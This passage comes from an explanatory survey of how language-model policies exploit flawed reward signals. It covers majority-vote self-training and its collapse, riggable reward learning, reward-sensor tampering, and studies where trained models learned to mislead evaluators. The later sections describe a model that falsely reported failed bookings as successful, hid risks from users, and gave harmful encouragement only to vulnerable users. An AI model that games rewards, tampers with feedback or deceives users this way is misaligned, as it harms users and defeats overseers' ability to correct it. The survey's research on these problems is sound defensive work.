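- It causes no drop of 0.05 or more on any of six diagnostic measures, such as bias, stability and the risk of reward hacking.
- It lowers the average diagnostic score by no more than 0.15.
- Its scores still differ enough between responses for the policy to learn from them.

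The system adopts the eligible proposal that best repairs the weakness, or keeps the current version if none improves on it. At step 25 of a writing run, for example, it tightened three criteria to penalise unfilled placeholders and invented details. The standard deviation of the scores on 48 responses rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.073.

Both parts of this procedure helped in role-play, where the full method scored 65.7. The score fell to 62.5 when Li and colleagues removed the comparison between proposals, and to 63.9 when they removed the option of keeping the current version. Some of the benefit probably comes from the agent, a much stronger model than the 4-billion-parameter policy. The agent can misjudge responses, but its mistakes are less likely to match the judge's.

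### Repairing the mistakes a policy has found

A developer who catches a policy exploiting a judge can label the offending responses as wrong and retrain the judge on them. These labels are an outside check and should remove that error, but they provide much less information about errors the policy has not exploited.

The errors a policy finds depend partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi report ten runs trained against a judge that only accepted or rejected answers. Five collapsed, mostly onto one kind of worthless answer that the policy settled on within about 170 steps. A developer who collected false positives from only one run could easily miss errors that another run would exploit.

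Suppose a judge wrongly accepts two kinds of worthless answer, and the untrained policy produces the first in 5% of its responses and the second in 0.01%. Retraining the judge to reject the first kind may be enough to protect the next run, because wrongly accepted answers that are rare at the start often become rarer during training, as they did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. But the judge still accepts the second kind, and a policy may learn to exploit this if it trains for longer or tends to give different answers.

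Li and colleagues tested EvoRS without ongoing repairs. They took the final reward system from a completed run, including all the repairs the agent had adopted, and used it unchanged to train a new policy from the start. In role-play, the new policy scored 60.6, slightly below the untrained model's 60.9 and well below the 65.7 of the original policy, which had trained while the repairs were under way. In writing, the new policy scored 56.3 and the original policy scored 57.0.

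The new policy may have found weaknesses in the reward system that the first never reached. Or criteria designed for a well-trained policy may have given one early in training too little to learn from. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but either one means a reward system repaired for one policy may not suit the next.

Some reward hacking remained even with continuous repair. Li and colleagues audited the writing responses using categories hidden from the agent, and 6.5% showed signs of reward hacking, compared with 7.7% before training and 13.8% after training with a fixed rubric. A developer who retrains a judge should therefore test it with a new search for errors, preferably run by a different policy, because the old examples are now part of the judge's training data.

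## Models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

A judge with its own weights can at least disagree with the policy. Some methods give up even that and use one model as both policy and filter. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, describe a version on which many later methods build. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions of a test without seeing the answers:

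1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program finds the most common final answer, which becomes the question's pseudo-label. (Researchers call this a majority vote, although the winner may have less than half of the votes.)
3. The program takes 32 of the 64 answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
4. GRPO or a similar method makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the updated model votes the next time the question comes up.

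Other methods reward the model's confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from treating every token as equally likely. The score is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's, KL(uniform ‖ model), averaged over the answer's tokens. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the score is 0 if each has a probability of 50%, 0.51 if one has 90%, and 1.61 if one has 99%.

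### The sharpening theorem

A vote rewards the answer that the model already favours, so training should make that answer more common. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the share of the model's outputs that give the majority answer. As Lambert's derivation showed, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. The majority answer has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, so its new share is

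p′ = p·e^(1/β) / [p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p].

Dividing by the new share of all other answers gives a simpler form:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

Each step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer, whether right or wrong, by e^(1/β), which is 2.72 when β is 1. At that value, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64%, then 83%, then 93%.

If the steps continue, p approaches 1 and the model ends up always giving the answer it favoured at the start, which is a pure case of sharpening. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result for majority voting.

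The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote (a stable majority) and that every update raises that answer's share (effective learning). The proof also assumes that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum, because a share that rises by ever smaller amounts could stall below 1.

Real updates go only part of the way. If each covers a tenth of the distance, the 40% answer rises to 42.4% after one update and 44.9% after two. The calculation also uses the latest policy as the reference at every step. If the reference stayed at the original policy, the answer would rise to 64% and stay there. The standard training runs by He and colleagues had no KL penalty, so the figures for β = 1 illustrate the direction of the change but not its speed.

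He et al. checked the assumptions by training on single problems from MATH-500, with 1,024 sampled answers in each vote. On the four problems they report, the most common answer's share rose from between 7 and 15% to between 98.5 and 99.8% after 50 steps, and the same answer stayed in the lead throughout.

The majority is less stable with fewer votes. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and ties are broken at random, the less common answer wins about 5% of votes among 64 answers but 29% of votes among 8, the number He and colleagues normally used. These chances are the same whether the less common answer is right or wrong, so its win can correct an error or introduce one.

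Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding the average log-probability of its tokens. Only 3 of the 25 runs changed whether the model's most probable answer was right, two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, training made the model's initial answer more probable.

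The theorem covers only voting. He and colleagues outline a proof for most confidence rewards, but self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

### Gains beyond the model's own vote

If training sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, the model's final accuracy could not exceed that of the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues' results were well above this limit. The table shows the accuracy of single answers before and after training on each test's own questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other three tests are mathematics competitions or problems drawn from them.

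| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% | – |

On MATH-500, a vote among 64 answers from the untrained Qwen model was right 66.4% of the time. After training, a single answer was right 83.4% of the time.

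Some of this gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, and its answers averaged 624 tokens. A model that does worse on easier problems is probably failing to finish its answers or to put them in the expected form, and rewarding agreement among its better-formed answers can teach it to do both.

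Memorised answers may also have contributed, as they may have with random rewards. Gupta and Joshi raise the same doubt about Qwen2.5-Math's results on AIME 2024, but it applies less to the Llama model's smaller gains.

### Wrong labels and correct rewards

The rise on AIME 2024 is surprising because the majority answer, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of the questions at the start of training. Even so, 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call the cause a "lucky hit". If the true answer is 10 and the majority answer is 7, an answer of 12 correctly gets a reward of 0. A wrong label causes a wrong reward only for answers that match it and answers that are right.

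Such cases were rare because the model's mistakes were spread across many different answers. Its most common answer made up 16.6% of its outputs on average. The 8% of rewards that were wrong must all fall on the 63% of questions with wrong labels, so about 13% of the rewards on those questions were wrong (8/63).

But reward accuracy is a poor measure of a filter when most answers are wrong. The model started with an accuracy of about 13%, so a filter that rejected everything would have assigned the correct reward about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing.

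J is more informative because it is 1 on questions with correct labels and negative on questions with wrong labels, however accurate the rewards are overall. The same holds for the wrong labels that Zhu and Kang studied.

Suppose 5% of the answers to a question are right, 10% share one wrong answer, and the other 85% are scattered among other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer wins the vote. The scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 85% of the rewards are correct. But the vote accepts none of the right answers and 10 of every 95 wrong ones, so J is −0.105. The table applies the sharpening formula to this question with β = 1.

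| Full steps | Right answers | Shared wrong answer | Scattered wrong answers | Correct rewards | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 23.2% | 72.5% | 72.5% | −0.24 |
| 2 | 3.1% | 45.1% | 51.9% | 51.9% | −0.47 |
| 3 | 1.7% | 69.1% | 29.2% | 29.2% | −0.70 |

The label stays equally wrong throughout training. Reward accuracy was high at the start only because the mistakes were spread across different answers, and training on the vote makes the answers converge.

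### Errors that cancel across questions

A negative J on most questions should have made the model worse on them, unless it was also learning from other questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that it was. Each update adds up changes from a whole batch of questions and applies them to one set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

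The effect of wrong labels then depends on how their errors add up. If they push the weights in unrelated directions, the total error grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the useful part of the update, which many questions share, grows in proportion to that number. Four times as many questions therefore give four times as much useful change but only twice as much error. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the useful part, and a larger batch doesn't help.

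To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the update from majority labels with that of the update from true answers. They used the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for the random choice of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the update still increased the expected number of right answers on 82% of them.

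They then reversed some of the true rewards. Reversing 20% at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing 20% by a shared rule, which selected the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, lowered it to 0.29, and reversing 31% this way made it slightly negative. The majority's mistakes behaved like random errors, even though each was a systematic error on its own question.

The final models differed despite the match at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with majority labels and, separately, with true answers. On MATH-500, single-answer accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority labels and 26.2 points with true answers. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true answers. Majority labels therefore mainly brought single answers up to the level of the vote, while true answers also made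 the vote much more accurate.

Over nine steps of the majority run, the errors also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The experiment was too short to show the long-term effect.

### Rise and collapse

He and colleagues trained for longer, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, Qwen3-1.7B-Base improved as much with majority labels as with true answers, and sometimes more. Then its accuracy on three competition tests fell while the majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps.

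Training settings affected when the model collapsed. Making many small updates from one batch of answers caused collapse within 20 steps, because the rewards came from votes by an older version of the model. A weak KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. Using more votes led to earlier collapse. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 answers per question and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full pass through the data with 8. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, which speeds up sharpening whether or not that answer is right. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

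The form of the collapse depends on the reward. A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer favours short answers, since every extra token lowers the product. Rewards that average the model's certainty over tokens can favour repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Under majority voting, a model can agree with itself most easily by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this in a model trained on science questions. By step 846, the model gave the same final answer to two unrelated problems and earned the full reward on both, although its written reasoning had reached the right answer each time.

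That is an error shared across questions, so it does not cancel out in a batch. Wilson and colleagues' account therefore fits the early gains, when mistakes are specific to each question, and may also explain why the gains end once training has produced mistakes that are shared across questions.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that self-training will help as long as a vote is more accurate than a single answer. Sharpening closes this gap, because the two must be equally accurate once all the answers agree. Even while the vote is more accurate on average, it may already be less accurate on some questions.

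How long a model can train before its rewards become unreliable depends strongly on its earlier training. Under the same training method, reward accuracy, the share of rewards that are correct, fell almost to zero by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for a Qwen model that had already trained on worked reasoning. He and colleagues propose using the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. Calculating reward accuracy as they define it requires true answers, although they describe the test as needing none.

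### Why small test sets are safer

The collapses came from training on thousands of problems, while Zuo and colleagues' tests contained at most a few hundred. When He and colleagues varied the number of problems and kept the number of updates at 600, the model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 avoided collapse and also improved results on AIME 2024.

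He et al. suggest that a model can fit a few problems through small, local changes. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Another possible reason is that under GRPO the model learns nothing more from a question once all its answers agree, which happens quickly with 32 problems.

In the most extreme test, the model trained on 32 problems chosen because its majority answer was wrong on nearly all of them. It still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. This result agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that what a model learns from a wrongly labeled question can still help it with others. It fits less well with their warning that errors may build up when training repeats the same questions, since this run repeated each problem hundreds of times.

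"Safe" here means that the model kept its ability on other problems. On the 32 problems it was trained on, the majority answer was never right after step 100, so training had entrenched the mistakes. This is a serious drawback because test-time training is usually meant to improve the answers to the questions used for training.

Average accuracy can hide the loss of problems that a model used to solve. Gupta and Joshi report a study of majority voting in which three models together lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while the accuracy of single answers stayed level or rose. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 20% to 0% on 22 out of 100 problems, rises from 60% to 90% on 40 others, and stays the same on the rest. Its average accuracy rises by 7.6 points, although it can no longer solve 22 problems that it used to solve sometimes.

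A user without the true answers cannot easily tell whether training has corrected or entrenched the model's errors on a given problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal framework for when majority-vote labels can be trusted. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, a method that tries to intervene when correct answers begin to disappear from the vote, though its reward still depends on the model's own answers.

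### Frozen and updated self-scorers

A model can score its own confidence using its current weights or a frozen copy of its original weights. The policy cannot change the frozen copy, so that option might seem safer. Zhao and colleagues compared the two while training on mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward.

With the frozen scorer, the policy began exploiting an error in the scorer near step 100. It learned to pad its answers with unrelated material that the scorer rated highly, and its answers became much longer while its accuracy collapsed. With the updated scorer, training remained stable for the whole run, but Gupta and Joshi report that the run lasted 150 steps, only about 50 steps past the point where the frozen scorer failed.

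In separate runs, training with the updated scorer worked almost as well on math as training with true answers. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with self-certainty as the reward, and to 63.6% with either true answers or a vote. On programming problems, which were not part of the training, its accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with self-certainty but fell to 8.5% with true answers.

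An updated scorer may still be riskier in the long run, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the model has two possible one-token answers with odds of 2 to 1, the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability, β is 1, and the KL penalty always refers to the original model. With a frozen scorer, the best policy has odds of 4 to 1, and training stops there. With an updated scorer, the new odds widen the difference in reward, so the best policy's odds rise to 8 to 1, then 16 to 1, and so on without limit. Updating the scorer therefore removes the fixed target that the policy could exploit, but also removes the limit on sharpening.

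Longer experiments support the concern, but not uniformly. In He and colleagues' comparison of five rewards, self-certainty was among the slowest to decline and did not collapse within one pass of about 265 steps. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless list this study as one of two in which self-certainty collapsed over longer runs, and they treat the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues as unresolved.

Majority labels can also come from either the frozen original model or the current one. Wilson and colleagues found that the frozen model's labels were nearly as accurate, but training on them produced much less of the update that true answers would give. They suggest labelling with the current model and using fresh, varied questions, so that mistakes remain unrelated to one another.

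Co-Rewarding, another method in the survey, gets its labels from a teacher model that slowly follows the policy, and also rewards agreement across differently worded versions of a question. A slowly updated teacher is harder to exploit than a frozen one and passes on new mistakes less quickly than a fully updated one. But it comes from the same model as the policy, so it is likely to share any mistake the model made before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, methods that stabilise training without outside information only delay collapse and cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. They say that proof checks or purchased labels for a well-chosen fifth of the problems can prevent collapse.

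## When the policy influences the labels its reward model learns from

Retraining a reward model on fresh labels corrects its mistakes only if the labeller recognises them. A policy can interfere with this by controlling what the labeller sees or by changing the labeller's judgement. For example, it might leave a failed step out of its report or persuade a human labeller that a wrong answer is right.

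Suppose a labeller accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. If the policy learns to write wrong answers that the labeller accepts 85% of the time, J falls to −0.05. The labels then contain the error that the policy can exploit, so collecting more of them only reinforces it in the reward model.

### Learning processes that an agent can rig

An agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it may gain by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and then adopts the answer as the goal. A child who adopts banking earns a reward of 10 and one who adopts medicine earns 1, because banking is the easier career to succeed in.

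Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions after each complete history of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. The process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function the agent will learn on average, and unriggable otherwise. The child's rule can have any of these properties, depending on what the parents would say.

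| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Property |
|---|---|---|
| The same career, equally likely to be either | None, since both answers reveal the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, with even chances | The answer may differ, but "banker" has a 50% chance either way | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | The child chooses the career | Riggable |

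In the last case, a child who knows the answers in advance and maximises reward asks the mother. The child still asks her if doing so loses 1 point whichever career follows, because the resulting reward of 9 is higher than the 1 available from asking the father. But asking her is then the worse action by both the banker's standard and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when, under some relabelling of its reward functions, the best policy incurs a guaranteed loss of this kind.

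An agent may also avoid learning. In a simulation on a small grid, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither kept giving the two rewards equal weight. It went straight to the banker's prize, which it calculated was worth 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). Under the doctor reward, which it would have learned by asking, it scored −0.1.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the reward is a fixed fact about the environment, new evidence can move the agent's estimate in either direction, but the average of the possible new estimates equals the old one, whatever the agent chooses to observe. The converse holds only in a weaker form. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, so the two lead to the same optimal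 behaviour.

Despite this equivalence, an unriggable process can still be unsafe. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if it wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Whether or not it swaps, the chance that it will be assigned the reward for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap.

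Armstrong and colleagues' remedy bases the reward on what the labeller would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. If the default is to ask the mother, her answer determines the reward whatever the agent does. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but someone must choose the default and estimate an answer that the labeller may never give.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that letting people modify a learning process while it runs, which allows them to correct it, will almost certainly make it riggable. Their theory assumes an agent that knows how its actions will affect what it learns. Iterated RLHF lets people make such modifications, but its policy normally trains on the current reward model's scores and earns nothing directly for changing the next one.

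### Corrupted rewards and the need for several sources

An agent's reward data may also be wrong only in some situations. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward from the observed reward and calls any difference between them corruption. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

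Without an assumption about which rewards are corrupt, no agent can do well in every possible world. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to compensate, so that the agent observes the same rewards. A policy therefore behaves identically in both, so if it earns a true reward of 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other.

Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible, where regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the world in question. The receiver that inverted every symbol had the same problem, because its signal fit the opposite message equally well.

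Knowing that rewards are corrupt in only a few situations may not help an agent. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent observes the reward for a situation only while it is in that situation, so it can't check that reward against observations made elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues prove that even an agent that treats observed rewards as evidence about true ones can suffer nearly the maximum regret.

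The agent does better if it can learn the reward for one situation while in another, such as learning about the shower while standing in the kitchen. Suppose at most q of the places where it receives reports are corrupt. It can then learn a situation's true reward from a report received in a place known to be safe, or from reports received in more than 2q places. If q is 1, reports from three places are enough, because at most one is wrong and the other two agree. The reports could include careful human evaluations in a laboratory or stories that describe how people value different outcomes.

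This theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, and Everitt and colleagues note that an evaluator's misjudgements probably need different assumptions. If three labellers read the same persuasive but wrong answer, they may all accept it, and a majority vote would then confirm the error. A program that runs the answer against test cases would be a more useful second source, because persuasion doesn't affect it.

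If no second source is available, limiting optimisation can still help. Everitt and colleagues analyse quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among situations whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Its average regret is at most about 6% of the maximum when at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can stay wherever it likes. An agent that seeks the single highest observed reward could instead end up in a corrupt situation such as the shower.

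### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action that may corrupt the feedback from the action that the feedback is about. Their agents learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent therefore maximises only the next rating, not the sum of future ones. In ordinary approval training, the supervisor rates the action that the agent has just taken. Decoupled approval works as follows:

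1. The policy draws two actions independently for the current situation.
2. The agent carries out the first.
3. The supervisor rates the second, called the query.
4. The rating updates the policy's probability of choosing the query action.

Suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary training, tampering gets a rating of 10 and honesty gets 1. With decoupling, if the policy tampers 20% of the time, tampering adds an average of 2 to the rating of either query. The honest query then averages 3 and the tampering query 2, so the honest action still rates 1 higher, as it should. Uesato and colleagues prove that this kind of corruption leaves the average update unchanged, although it adds noise.

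The method was tested in a simulated room where an agent collected apples. The feedback was stored as the distance between two movable blocks, so the agent could change its feedback by moving a block. The supervisor's ratings contained no penalty for tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |
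| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |

The agent in the first row had no incentive to tamper, so its 6% presumably reflects accidental contact with the blocks. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came with the switch to approval, before decoupling was added. An agent that maximises only the next rating gains nothing by setting up a later opportunity to tamper. The approval ratings also contained more information than ordinary rewards, so the comparison between those methods is not entirely fair. Decoupling cut tampering by half or more relative to ordinary approval, which is a fairer comparison.

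The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it eventually found forms of tampering that the detector missed, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor has to judge the long-term effects of an action the agent may never take, without seeing them. In these experiments, a network trained on the true reward supplied the ratings, and most runs lasted about 100 million steps. The results therefore show how well decoupling works with accurate and plentiful ratings, which people may not be able to provide.

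The proof also requires tampering to raise the ratings of all queries equally. Suppose it adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. If the policy tampers 20% of the time, the tampering query gets an average rating of 2, compared with 1 for the honest query, so training reinforces tampering. At a 5% rate, the tampering query averages only 0.5 and training suppresses tampering. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandising and suspect that decoupling can still work while they are rare. A response that persuades a labeller to value similar responses would probably be self-aggrandising.

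### A loop that has settled and one that has settled well

Retraining may eventually stop changing the reward model even if the policy keeps influencing the labels. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed the theory that Wolf and colleagues applied to reward models in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The paper distinguishes a stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, from a performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it produces. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), most research in the field has concerned convergence to stable models.

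Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads would be 60% without a prediction, and a prediction adds 30% of the amount by which it exceeds 50%. A prediction of 60% then raises the chance to 63%. Retraining changes the prediction to 63%, which raises the chance to 63.9%, and so on until both settle at about 64.3%.

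This stable prediction exactly matches the coin's chance of heads, but it does not have the lowest possible loss. A prediction of 75% would raise the chance of heads to 67.5%. That prediction would be 7.5 points too high, but its average squared error would be 0.225 instead of 0.230, because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Minimising the loss can therefore favour a less accurate estimate of the chance of heads. If the coin were a person's opinion, the lower loss would come from making that person more predictable.

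A stable model is close to an optimal one if its influence on the data is weak and the loss is well behaved. The distance between their parameters is at most 2Lε/γ, where ε measures how strongly a change in the model changes the data, L measures how sharply the loss responds to the data, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. When the influence is strong, this bound becomes too loose to be useful, and retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the prediction alternates between 0 and 1 with each retraining, forever.

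Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful result for strong influence. It assumes that each outcome has a stable part s, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the model's current prediction. With a penalty δ on large predictions, the update is

new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ).

Predictions settle at s/(1 + δ − β) if |β| < 1 + δ. A large enough penalty δ therefore makes predictions settle for any fixed amount of influence β, at values proportional to the stable part s.

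This depends on the influence being even. Suppose a site predicts how long people will watch two videos, with stable parts of 3 and 2, and sets δ to 1. If β is 1 for both videos, the predictions settle at 3 and 2, in the right order. If β is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, they settle at 1.5 and 2, so the worse video ranks higher. A policy that influences some labellers more than others could cause a similar reversal.

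If the influence is constant, two retraining steps are enough to calculate β. If the prediction for the second video starts at 0, retraining moves it to 1 and then to 1.5. The second change is half the first, so β/(1 + δ) is one half and β is 1. Subtracting the influence leaves the stable part, 2. The calculation fails if the influence changes between rounds, as it would if a policy were learning to persuade. The stable part may also be wrong, since it includes any prejudice that labellers had before the model influenced them.

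### Human evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether people became worse at judging a model's answers after the model had trained on an imperfect reward. They used one 7-billion-parameter model for questions about long passages and another for programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and did not know whether it came from the trained model. Their false positive rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

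| Task and training reward | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, and their wrong programs more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort does not explain the result. A model trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

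The cause is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In the ICLR Blogposts version, they add that they do not question the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

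The evaluators still accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, which suggests that outputs that exploit a flawed reward can also fool people. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such outputs. Wen and colleagues did not train a new reward model on the misled evaluators' judgements, so the experiment did not run the full feedback loop.

### Training directly on users' feedback

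*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) closes the feedback loop, but with simulated users. In each round, a language model playing the user rated conversations with the latest version of the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers then trained the policy directly on the positive and negative ratings, without a separate reward model.

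Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though Llama was already safety-trained. In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the assistant learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. In the first setting the assistant conceals information from the labeller, while in the second it changes the experience that the labeller's later ratings depend on.

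The influence could also vary greatly between users. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. Llama learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, but behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

Filtering the training data only partly helped. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful, regardless of the user's rating. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed. In therapy and politics, the filter could detect most harmful behaviour, but Llama still learned some of it from borderline conversations that passed.

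It is uncertain how far Williams and colleagues' results with simulated users apply to real ones. They chose settings in which they expected problems, and described the one about harmful advice as unrealistic. They cited Wen and colleagues' study of real evaluators as support, but a later review by Chandna and colleagues weakened that support. Carroll worked on both the review and the simulated-user study. The simulations do show that a simple training method can find and exploit a small group of users if their feedback rewards doing so.

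Ordinary safety tests can easily miss such a group. With 2% of users vulnerable, Llama scored no differently on tests of flattery and toxicity than it had before training. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues suggest closely inspecting suspicious outputs from the kinds of conversation used in training, because general tests may not include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

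## How much outside checking keeps the loop correcting errors

A developer who suspects that a filter has learned the errors in its training signal may add a second filter and trust only the items that both accept. Suppose each filter accepts 20% of wrong items. If their errors are independent, 4% of wrong items pass both (0.2 × 0.2), but if they make the same errors, 20% still pass.

The rate of agreement between two filters doesn't reveal this problem. On wrong items, filters with independent errors agree 68% of the time and filters with identical errors always agree, so a developer who picked the pair that agreed more often would pick the one that provides no check.

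### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement between annotators can measure accuracy if their errors are independent. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. It starts with a guess at the right labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each annotator's error rates against that guess. It then recalculates the probability of each label, giving more weight to more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

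The idea is easiest to see with three annotators who answer yes or no and are equally likely to err on either answer. Let e be twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. If errors are independent, twice the agreement rate of two annotators, minus 1, equals the product of their values of e. Three agreement rates therefore give three products, and

e₁² = (e₁e₂)(e₁e₃) / (e₂e₃).

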